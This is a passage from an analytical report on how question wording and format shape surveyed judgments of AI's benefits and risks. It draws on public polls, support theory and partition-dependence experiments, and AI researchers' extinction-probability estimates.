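| Society | 49% | 26% |
| The average American | 35% | 23% |
| You personally | 24% | 25% |

Twice as many people saw a serious risk to society as saw one to themselves, but the benefit ratings were nearly the same for both. Risks therefore exceeded benefits by 23 points for society but did not exceed them for respondents personally. Pew's 2026 survey found the same tendency with a question that asked for one overall judgment. Negative answers exceeded positive ones by 24 points for society and by 8 points for people's own lives.

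A small study by the polling firm Second Raven, *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, suggests that people decide for themselves whose benefits and risks to consider when the question doesn't specify. In October 2025, the firm put Ipsos's statement to 500 US adults and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information. Of these, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

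The difference is far too large to be chance, even with groups of about 320 and 180 people, but its cause is less clear. Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind, but the interviewer asked about that only after they had answered. Somebody who dislikes AI may mention job losses to justify an answer she gave for other reasons. The firm also didn't assign anyone to think about society. When Pew specified whose benefits and risks it meant and asked the same people both versions, the favorable share of those taking a side rose from 29% in one version to 43% in the other. The corresponding figures in Second Raven's study were 44% and 86%, so much of that gap probably comes from differences between the people in the two groups.

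The replication also failed to reproduce Ipsos's result, although Second Raven calls it familiar. In the replication, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, so 71% of those who took a side were favorable, compared with 51% for Ipsos. Identical wording produced a gap as large as many of the gaps between formats, so the samples or the answer options must have differed in some way that matters. One possible difference is how much the respondents use AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, people who had used AI heavily in the past month were 29% positive and 29% negative, while those who had not used it at all were 9% positive and 54% negative. A panel with many heavy users will make the public look friendlier to AI whatever the question.

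### Feelings and usefulness

Dreksler and colleagues point out that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it. Ipsos asked Americans about both, using the same agreement scale for statements about AI products and services. While 42% agreed that these have more benefits than drawbacks, 64% agreed that they make them nervous and 38% that they make them excited.

But feelings are not always more negative than judgments of usefulness. In the NBC poll, 26% of voters had a favorable view of AI and 46% had a negative one. Among those with a view either way, 36% were favorable, almost the same as the 37% on costs and benefits. (The title of Angelo (2026), *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, which covers the same poll, is hard to reconcile with the 54% of voters who did not have a negative view.) The specific words "nervous" and "concerned" are a better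 explanation than emotion in general, because a patient can be nervous about an operation and still be sure that she should have it.

Pew's question also made people compare two feelings that often go together. Its 10% are people who feel more excited than concerned, which excludes the 38% who feel both equally. Ipsos asked about each feeling separately, so the 38% it found to be excited can include many who are just as nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that the same people often report both emotions. Pew's 10% and Ipsos' 38% are therefore compatible, and neither measures how many people think AI is worth having.

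### Pew's two ratings, cross-tabulated

Pew also reported that 15% of adults rated both the risks and the benefits as high. This is enough to fill in a table for everyone:

| | Risks high | Risks not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits high** | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| **Benefits not high** | 42% | 33% | 75% |
| **Total** | 57% | 43% | 100% |

If the two ratings were unrelated, about 14% of people (0.25 × 0.57) would fall in the top left cell, and 15% actually do. Among people who saw high benefits, 60% also saw high risks, compared with 56% of everyone else. At this cut-off, there is no sign of the inverse correlation that Brauner and colleagues found among the German public.

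A moderate correlation would have been visible in this figure. If opinions of risk and benefit each followed a bell curve and correlated at −0.3, only about 10% of adults would be in the top left cell. Rounding and sampling error can explain a difference of about one percentage point in either direction, but not five.

Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 15% of adults answered "not sure" about benefits and 11% about risks, and the table counts all of them as "not high". If they are largely the same people, they enlarge the bottom right cell and make the two ratings look more positively related than they are. If everyone who was unsure about the risks was also unsure about the benefits, and the ratings were unrelated among people who gave both, about 16% of all adults would be in the top left cell instead of 14%. Other assumptions about the overlap give figures from 14% to 17%, so the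 true relationship could be slightly negative, slightly positive or zero.

The table's single threshold is a more serious limitation. It groups "medium" benefit ratings with "very low" ones, so the table would not show an inverse relationship that exists only among people who think AI has little or no benefit.

In a Pew survey, people who explained why they rated AI's benefits as low mostly talked about harms. Pew asked half the sample to explain a high or low benefit rating in their own words, and the other half to explain a high or low risk rating. Of the 421 people who explained a low benefit rating, 32% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Others mentioned misinformation (8%), job loss (7%), criminal misuse (7%) or loss of human control (7%). Only 9% said that they generally disliked AI or found it unnecessary, which was the category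 closest to a lack of benefits.

This looks like netting, but it also fits the affect heuristic, since people who dislike AI may give a low rating and then offer whatever complaint comes to mind. Either way, some of Pew's benefit ratings are not judgments of the benefits alone. It is harder to tell whether people also subtract benefits from risks. The evidence would be people's reasons for rating the risks as low, but only 119 people in the half that Pew asked about their risk ratings gave a low one, which was too few for Pew to analyze.

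Pew randomized the order of the two ratings and which rating people had to explain. Its data could therefore be used to test whether writing about AI's benefits changes the risk rating that follows. This would be a stronger test of an order effect than swapping the questions alone.

### What the net answer hides

In the cross-tabulation, 42% of adults rated AI's risks high but not its benefits, and 10% did the reverse. Eight months later, 40% told Pew that AI's impact on society would be negative, and 16% said it would be positive. So Pew's separate ratings, which allow only a rough comparison, and its net question lead to much the same conclusion about which view is more common.

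Separate questions about AI's benefits and risks distinguish two groups that a joint question can combine. When the questions were separate, 15% of respondents rated both high and 33% rated neither high. People in either group could reasonably answer a joint question with "equally positive and negative", although those who rated both high have far more reason to care how companies develop AI.

A net question also combines effects that people judge very differently. Across its two surveys in 2026, Annenberg asked about AI's impact in 13 areas. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 41 points for medical research, but negative answers exceeded positive ones by 63 points for privacy and data security, and also led in the other 11 areas. When asked in the summer about AI's overall impact on the US, people gave more negative answers than positive ones, by 21 points. Two people who agree about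 all 13 areas could still give opposite overall answers if one cares more about medical research and the other about privacy.

Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Between 2020 and 2026, the share choosing Research!America's statement about AI's potential fell from about 52% to 43%, while the share choosing the statement about its risks rose from about 33% to 49%. Research!America describes this as fewer people seeing a benefit and more people seeing risks. But because respondents had to choose between the statements, someone who had become more worried about AI could switch to the second while still seeing as much potential as before. The same shift could therefore appear even if nobody's estimate of the benefits had changed.

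## How does a probability change when its outcome is asked about alone?

A question about the chance of human extinction from AI mentions only one possible outcome. Skagerlund and colleagues found no sign that ratings change much when people judge only risk or only benefit, but probabilities differ from ratings because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people estimate probabilities when a question doesn't mention the alternatives, mostly using questions about illnesses, car faults and the weather.

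### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", so the two are equally probable. But people may give the longer description a higher probability.

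The theory starts from "support", which is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Support can come from statistics or from a vague impression. When exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, must be true, the theory gives the judged probability of A as

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is support. If rain tomorrow has a support of 3 for someone and a dry day has a support of 1, she will put the chance of rain at 75%.

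The other main assumption is that "unpacking" a description, which means spelling out what it includes, usually increases its support. Unpacking A therefore raises the estimate for A, and unpacking the alternatives to A lowers it. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* gives two reasons. A list can remind people of something they had overlooked, such as a hung jury when they are estimating the chance of a guilty verdict. It can also make a possibility they had already thought of more prominent.

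Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each with a support of 1. A person who is asked about only one of them has to compare it with "anything else". If she gives the three unnamed outcomes only half the weight they would have if she considered each in turn, her answer is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 40%. She would give the same answer for each of the other three, so her answers would add up to 160%. Psychologists call it subadditivity when the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole.

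With only two outcomes, the excess disappears. If one person judges the chance that a patient will die and another judges the chance that he will survive, their answers are s(die) ÷ (s(die) + s(survive)) and s(survive) ÷ (s(die) + s(survive)). These add to exactly 100% however badly people weigh the two outcomes, so both answers can still be wrong. For example, "survive" covers everything from another month to another thirty years. If people give it too little support because nobody has listed these possibilities, they will overestimate the chance of death and underestimate the chance of survival by the same amount.

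### A patient with a heart attack

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. They described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each physician estimated the probability of just one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate | Estimate if the unnamed outcomes had full weight |
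|---|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% | 6% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% | 13% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% | 33% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% | 48% |
| **Total** | **164%** | **100%** |

The last column is a calculation from support theory, not a measurement. It assumes that the physicians discounted the unnamed outcomes by the same factor whichever question they got. The corrected estimates add up to 100% if the physicians gave those outcomes about 41% of their proper weight. The correction cuts the smallest estimate by more than half and the largest by less than a third.

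The theory's prediction for two outcomes also held. The researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his stay, and half the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add to 99%. If people simply overestimated whatever they were asked about, this total should have been well above 100% too.

People who are asked about an outcome might also infer that it is fairly likely, since people seldom ask about things that cannot happen. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute. But it would have raised the students' total as well, and the Tel Aviv physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. This explanation is harder to dismiss for AI, because many people may take a survey question about extinction as a sign that experts consider it a serious risk.

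For the heart attack patient, all four groups of physicians overestimated the frequencies reported in the medical literature. Their estimates were therefore too high, not just higher than they would have been with a different question.

The groups were small, with about 13 physicians each, and each physician gave only one answer, so none could be inconsistent. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, found the same excess within individuals' own answers. They asked 115 people at Stanford University to estimate the probability of a student's major from one course the student had taken. The major had to be economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants judged all four, but the questions were mixed with others so that nobody would feel obliged to make the answers add up to 100%. All but seven people gave totals above 100%,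 although the instructions had pointed out that a 35% chance of one major leaves 65% for the rest.

Totals were higher for a course that suited any social scientist, such as statistics, than for one that suited none, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. When people judge one possibility alone, evidence that fits every possibility makes that one look stronger, and they do not allow enough for the alternatives having become stronger too. News of rapid AI progress may be evidence of this kind, since it makes both an extremely good and an extremely bad future easier to believe in. Both probabilities can rise without contradiction if middling futures become less likely, but people who judge each alone could raise the two by more, in total, than the probability they had given to middling futures.

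### Longer lists of alternatives

Naming more of the alternatives separately also changes the answer when people must make their probabilities add to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

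The short list named gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and the long list added three other diagnoses. The patient was the same in both versions, and "none of the above" in the short list already included the three extra diagnoses. Yet the doctors gave it 50% on average, and gave the same possibilities a total of 69% when the list named three of them. Their average estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% in the short list to 16% in the long one, while ectopic pregnancy fell only from 19% to 15%.

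Naming alternatives does not always raise their judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples of a category had no effect on its judged probability, and that naming unusual examples lowered it. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", a result that support theory in its original form rules out. Perhaps people judge the whole category by the examples, so that asthma and flu make natural causes seem rarer than heart disease and cancer would. If so, a question about extinction that mentioned only far-fetched alternatives might produce a higher estimate of extinction than one that mentioned none.

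### The pull towards equal shares

Listing possibilities in a question may also raise estimates less than asking for a separate probability for each. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked people how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Replacing "a school other than Wharton" with "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" did not raise the estimate, but asking for a separate probability for each school raised the total. Business schools that famous are hard to overlook, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation.

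Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore stay too close to 20% when the list has five categories, and to 10% when it has ten. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence because the estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided up, or partitioned.

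The effect also appears among experts on probability. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment with members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study and advise on decisions under uncertainty. Fox and Clemen asked them how many members the society would have in five years. One version of the question offered four ranges up to 1,000 and one above it, while the other offered one range up to 1,000 and four above it. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first version and 27% in the second.

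The simplest model of the effect is a weighted average of the equal share and what the person would say without its influence:

estimate = a/n + (1 − a)p

Here p is the person's underlying belief, n is the number of categories, and a is the pull towards equal shares, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the person ignores what she knows). An event that covers several categories gets an equal share for each. Clemen and Ulu (2008) use a model of this form in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*.

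In the membership experiment, the equal shares were 20% and 80%, which are 60 points apart, and the answers differed by 15 points, so the pull was 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25. The underlying belief comes out at about 9%, so both versions of the question seem to have raised the estimate.

The pull is stronger when people know less. Fox and Clemen also asked business students where two stock indexes would finish the year. A close at 4,000 or below was one of four categories in one version and covered three of the four in the other. For the NASDAQ, which the students knew fairly well, the median probabilities of such a close were 25% and 50%, so the pull was 0.5. For the Jakarta index, which most of them knew nothing about, the medians were 25% and 75%, exactly the equal shares.

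### The same belief in three questions

Suppose someone believes an AI catastrophe has a 2% probability, and her pull towards equal shares is 0.25, as in the membership experiment. If a survey asks only about catastrophe, the categories are "it happens" and "it doesn't", so n is 2.

| Question | Equal share × 0.25 | Belief × 0.75 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe alone (n = 2) | 12.5% | 1.5% | 14% |
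| One line in a list of five | 5% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| One line in a list of ten | 2.5% | 1.5% | 4% |

Her estimate is seven times her belief when she is asked the single question, more than three times her belief with the five-way list, and twice her belief with the ten-way list. A list would need 50 categories for her estimate to match a belief of 2%.

How the designer divides the outcomes into categories matters as much as the length of the list. If three of the ten lines were different kinds of catastrophe, her answers for them would add to 0.25 × 30% + 1.5% = 9%, more than she gave catastrophe in the five-way list. A designer could therefore raise or lower the figure for catastrophe by splitting or merging categories, without asking about any outcome alone. This means that full-range questions are not a neutral standard for judging single-outcome questions.

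The 14% also depends on her starting near 50%, and not everyone does. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that wording can suggest a different starting point. They asked Chicago students how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked instead how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which brings all seven days to mind, the median was 15%.

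Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated this with 603 Americans and found smaller effects. The averages for Sunday were 32% and 27%, an implied pull of about 0.15. Across five questions, the implied pull ranged from 0.04 to 0.47. Even with the wording meant to suggest 50%, only 19% of people answered within five points of it, while 34% answered close to one in seven. Many people evidently think of the seven days without being prompted. A list of possible outcomes is less obvious for the future of AI, so more people may fall back on "yes or no".

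The weakest result is the most relevant to rare events. Ding and Feldman asked for the probability that a particular company would beat the other 29 in a stock index, which would be about 3% if all 30 had equal chances. The wording made no reliable difference to the estimates, which averaged 20% and 18%. It also made no difference when people chose between bets, although it had in the original study.

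Participants estimated both the chance that each event would happen and the chance that it would not. For the five questions in both wordings, the average sum of the two estimates was between 93% and 102%. This agrees with support theory's prediction for two outcomes, but it is weaker evidence than the Toronto experiment, because people who give both estimates can make them add up to 100%.

### Extremely good outcomes

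Neither explanation depends on whether an outcome is bad. If asking only about extinction raises the estimate for it, asking only about an end to disease and poverty should raise the estimate for that too.

The explanations predict different increases in a good outcome's probability. In the table, "equal shares" uses a pull of 0.25 and compares a five-way list with a single question. "Discounting" uses support theory and compares a complete list, in which every outcome gets its full weight, with a single question. It assumes, as for the physicians, that people give unnamed outcomes 41% of their proper weight.

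| Underlying belief | Equal shares: in the list, then alone | Discounting: in the list, then alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5%, then 14% | 2%, then 5% |
| 30% | 27.5%, then 35% | 30%, then 51% |
| 60% | 50%, then 57.5% | 60%, then 79% |

If answers are pulled towards equal shares, every outcome gains 7.5 points when it is asked about alone. This includes an outcome that the person thinks 60% likely, though her answer stays slightly below her belief. With discounting, the likelier outcomes gain far more points, but the unlikely one more than doubles. Under both explanations, an unlikely outcome grows by the largest factor. If someone thinks catastrophe improbable and a very good future fairly likely, asking about each alone would therefore exaggerate the probability of catastrophe proportionally more than that of a very good future.

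The Tel Aviv physicians' answers fit discounting better. The four separate answers added up to 164%. If a pull towards 50% had caused the whole excess over 100%, each answer would have moved 64% of the way to 50%, and none would have been below 32%. But the physicians put death in hospital at 14% on average. The membership experiment is easier to explain by equal shares. Both tendencies are probably real, and whether a belief of 2% becomes an answer nearer 5% or 14% depends on which is stronger.

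### What would count against this account

Almost all of these experiments concern events that people understand much better than advanced AI, so the account could fail there. The most direct test is to give random halves of a sample the same AI outcome, described in the same words, once alone and once in a list. If the estimates were no higher when people judged the outcome alone, both explanations would be in trouble. (One such failure could be due to odd alternatives in the list, in view of what Sloman and colleagues found, but a run of failures with different lists could not.)

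The test should include an extremely good outcome, because discounting and a pull towards equal shares would affect good and bad outcomes alike. If only the estimates of catastrophe rose, a better explanation would be fear, or that people take a question about a disaster as a hint that it is likely.

Another test would be to ask one group for the probability that AI causes human extinction and another group for the probability that it does not. The average answers should add to about 100%. A total of 120% would mean that people overestimate whatever a question is about, the explanation that the Toronto students' answers seemed to rule out.

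Partition dependence can also be tested without a single-outcome question. Dividing "extremely bad" into three lines should raise the total probability given to extremely bad outcomes, and merging the good outcomes into one line should lower their total. If neither happened, respondents' tendency to spread probability evenly across the lines would be too weak to explain much about AI forecasts, and any difference between asking separately and asking jointly would have to come from forgotten or discounted alternatives.

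## What do AI researchers answer when asked about catastrophe alone and about all outcomes?

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about catastrophe both alone and in a list of outcomes. This is nearly a direct test of whether the format matters, but the same people answered both questions.

### The questions and the answers

The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, and 15% took part. Early in the survey, everyone got the full-range question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the results page of the group that ran the survey, summarizes the 2,704 answers:

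| Long-run impact | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% |
| Extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% |

At the end of the survey, each respondent got, at random, one of three questions about a single outcome. Half got a basic version about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A quarter got the same question limited to the next 100 years. The other quarter got a version that named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

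| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" in the full-range question | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Worried researchers may have been more eager to take the survey, but this doesn't seem to explain the median. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5%.

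### The same median but a higher mean

The median answer was 5% for both the full-range question and the basic extinction question, but the mean was 9% for the first and 16.2% for the second. Most of the difference was among the higher answers. On the full-range question, one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 25%, while a quarter gave at least 19% when asked about extinction or disempowerment alone.

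The median doesn't reflect some of the change, because people prefer round numbers. Few answer 7%, so a median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% rose from 38% to 47%, and a few more percentage points would have raised the median to 10%.

Some of the rise may come from people who answer 50% because they have no idea. If 18% of respondents went from an average of 9% to 50%, the mean would rise by about 7 points, which is the whole gap. The full-range question discourages this answer, since 50% for catastrophe leaves only 50% for the four other outcomes. The full-range answer is probably closer to what people believe if they say 50% to mean "I don't know", but the four milder outcomes might pull the answer too low for people who really think the chance is 50%.

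The unchanged median doesn't fit well with either discounted alternatives or a pull towards equal shares, though both could produce a gap. At the strengths found among the Tel Aviv physicians and the decision analysts, either would have raised a typical answer from 5% to between 11% and 13%. However, the AI researchers had given a figure for extremely bad outcomes earlier in the survey, and many may have repeated it.

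### Do the questions cover the same outcomes?

Unlike the extinction questions, the full-range question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. This should make the extinction estimates lower, because a person who doubts that such machines will ever exist has a reason to consider AI less dangerous. Suppose she thinks they have a 90% chance of existing, and a 9% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes if they do. That contributes 8.1 percentage points to her overall estimate. To reach 16.2%, she would have to believe that weaker AI has an 81% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment in the remaining 10% of cases.

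The outcomes also differ. "Extremely bad" seems broader, since it could include a permanent worldwide dictatorship in which some humans remain in charge. This too should have made the full-range figure higher. But some researchers may think humanity could lose control to machines and still live fairly well, and so count disempowerment as only "on balance bad". That category had a mean of 18%, so if about 7 of those percentage points were for disempowerment, the two formats would give the same figure. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear which catastrophes respondents had in mind, and says some of them wrote about risks other than extinction.

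The order of the questions is another possible cause. Between the full-range question and the extinction question, some respondents considered an argument that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals, and this may have made catastrophe seem more likely. Grace and colleagues didn't randomize which format came first, so the effect of the format can't be separated from the effect of the questions in between.

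The 2022 survey is a further reason for doubt. It included the same full-range question and the same basic extinction question, but the gap between them was much smaller:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% |
| Mean for extinction or disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Gap | 1.7 points | 7.2 points |

If the format caused the gap, it should have caused a similar one in both years. Only 149 people answered the basic extinction question in 2022, so its mean is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, but matching the 2023 gap would have required a mean of about 21%, three standard errors higher. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between the two surveys, which may have affected the answers. More than a quarter of the 2022 respondents also dropped out before the end, compared with 5% in 2023, so the two questions in 2022 reached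 somewhat different people.

In 2023, researchers gave a higher average probability to extinction or disempowerment when asked about it alone than to "extremely bad" outcomes in a list, although the assumption about machine intelligence should have had the opposite effect. The answers do not show that asking about catastrophe alone caused the difference. The anonymized answers are public, so an analyst could pair each person's two estimates and see whether a few people gave much higher estimates when asked about catastrophe alone or many gave slightly higher ones.

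### Naming a cause

The three extinction questions allow a cleaner comparison, because Grace and colleagues assigned them at random. The question that named loss of control produced a mean estimate of 19.4%, compared with 16.2% for the basic question. Its estimate should have been the lower one, because loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. People could also cause it deliberately, for example with weapons that AI helped them design. Based on the reported standard deviations, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred surveys. The means in 2022 differed in the same direction (20.5% and 15.7%).

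Perhaps naming a cause helped people imagine how the catastrophe could happen. Some may also have misread the question and given the probability that humans will be unable to control AI, whatever the consequences. Either way, rewording a question about a single outcome can raise the estimate, even when neither version mentions the other outcomes.

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the mean answer by 1.8 points, a difference that chance could explain. Researchers evidently thought that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would most likely come this century or soon after.

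### Extremely good outcomes

The survey had no single-outcome question about an extremely good future. The closest was about how likely technological progress was to become much faster, for example by a factor of ten, within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 80%, but faster progress could be good or bad.

Researchers therefore estimated the probability of catastrophe both alone and in a list of outcomes, but the probability of great benefits only in the list. If asking about an outcome alone raises its estimate, the survey can't show whether it does so equally for good and bad outcomes. Comparing the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, asked about alone, with the 23% for "extremely good" from the list would mix the two formats. The corresponding means within the list are 9% and 23%.

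Grace and colleagues found that 64% of researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68%, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

Risk and benefit may still be inversely correlated among experts. The 64% includes both someone who gives 60% to "extremely good" and 1% to "extremely bad" and someone who does the reverse. About 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Among net optimists the share was 48%, so among everyone else it must have been about 78%.

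But the format produces part of that difference, because the five probabilities have to total 100%. If all five varied equally and people had no tendency to link any particular pair, any two would still correlate at −0.25. Brauner and colleagues' correlation of −0.30 among AI experts is better evidence of a link, because the experts' ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

The researchers' overall view seems to depend less on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked 216 computer science professors for an overall judgment of where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these professors, 72% were optimistic, close to the 68% of AI researchers whose separate probabilities favored good outcomes.

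### Later surveys

The full-range question is older than the extinction questions. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in the two later surveys. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel considered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe of this kind by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

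The experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, and they seem to have assumed about the same risk from causes other than AI in both scenarios. With rapid progress, the median for all causes was 15%, which leaves about 5 points for pandemics, nuclear war and everything else unrelated to AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's share is 2 points, the total is about 7, which again leaves about 5 for other causes. Medians don't combine exactly, so these remainders are approximate.

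The panel's forecasts of AI's benefits are in different units. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a survey from June and July 2026, which began less than a week after the one on risks ended. The median expert's forecasts included:

| Outcome | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
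| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert also expected annual economic growth in advanced economies to reach 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%. Most groups expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay close to 5.5 out of 10, whatever the pace of AI progress.

These forecasts show how large the experts expect particular benefits to be, but not how likely they think an extremely good future is. They also don't subtract the risks. For example, an expert can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and still give a median forecast of 95 years for life expectancy.

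*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports two other questions to the panel that come closer to an overall judgment. When asked about AI's net impact on the US over 20 years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be positive. The panelists also divided 100% among levels of impact by 2040. On average, experts gave 24% to an impact like that of agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans. These levels measure only the size of the impact, so an enormous benefit and an enormous disaster would both count as high. The panel has therefore not repeated Grace and colleagues' comparison.

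### Percentages and "1 in X"

How people write down a probability can affect their estimate far more than whether other outcomes are listed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for the same event was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave graduates from that sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the two sets of answers differed by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 2% into one in tens of millions. By comparison, the means for "extremely bad" and for extinction or disempowerment differed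 by a factor of less than two.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which caused the difference. The lightning example may have anchored answers, since anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning has to choose a number above 300,000. People also misread the "1 in X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that they may think 1 in 700 is a greater chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Someone who makes this mistake could write a very large number to express a very large risk.

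Percentages may have the opposite problem if people think only in whole numbers and can't express a tiny chance. AI Impacts doubts that this explains the researchers' median of 5%, because a person who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would probably round it to 0% or 1%, and many researchers gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as a tiny chance. This argument is good for people who have a definite probability in mind, but weaker for people who have none and write 5% to mean "unlikely".

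The tournament also provides some evidence against the idea that people overestimate catastrophe because they forget the alternatives. The AI specialists and superforecasters spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones, so the superforecasters had time to point out any ways things could go well that the specialists had overlooked. Karger and colleagues report that neither side moved the other much.

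### Answers in bands

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed an audience at Harvard, who chose among seven bands from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%". Before the event, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, calculated from the midpoints of the bands. Their median answer was in the 40–60% band, and 57% of them chose a band at 40% or higher.

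The audience did not tick bands at random, since 61% chose the same band again after the event, compared with about 14% expected by chance. But random ticking would have produced almost the same results: an average of 50% using the bands' midpoints, a median in the 40–60% band, and 57% of answers at 40% or higher, because four of the seven bands are in that range. A pull towards the middle of the scale could have raised the estimates of people who thought catastrophe unlikely, and the published averages can't show how much it did.

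Bands also distort the comparison with AI researchers. The researchers' median answer, 5%, falls in the 5–20% band, which has a midpoint of 12.5%. Recording their answers in the same way would have more than doubled their median.

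## What do these errors do to a cost-benefit analysis of advanced AI?

A cost-benefit analysis estimates the gains and losses from a technology or policy, puts both on one scale, and subtracts the losses from the gains. Some errors in the estimates change only the size of the result, while others can change its sign.

The first few examples use invented numbers. Suppose that advanced AI's true benefit is 80 and its true harm is 60, in some common unit such as billions of dollars, so the true balance is 20. (An analyst could not do this with ratings from 1 to 7, which have no unit.)

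### Netting

Suppose people reduce each answer by 30% of the other side. They report a benefit of 80 − 18 = 62 and a harm of 60 − 24 = 36, so the balance is 26 instead of 20. If B is the true benefit, H the true harm and k the fraction that people subtract, the reported balance is

(B − kH) − (H − kB) = (1 + k)(B − H).

Equal netting therefore makes the balance 1.3 times its true size but never turns a net benefit into a net harm. It can still change a decision if the analyst compares the balance with another figure. If developing the technology costs 23, a true balance of 20 doesn't cover the cost, but a reported balance of 26 does.

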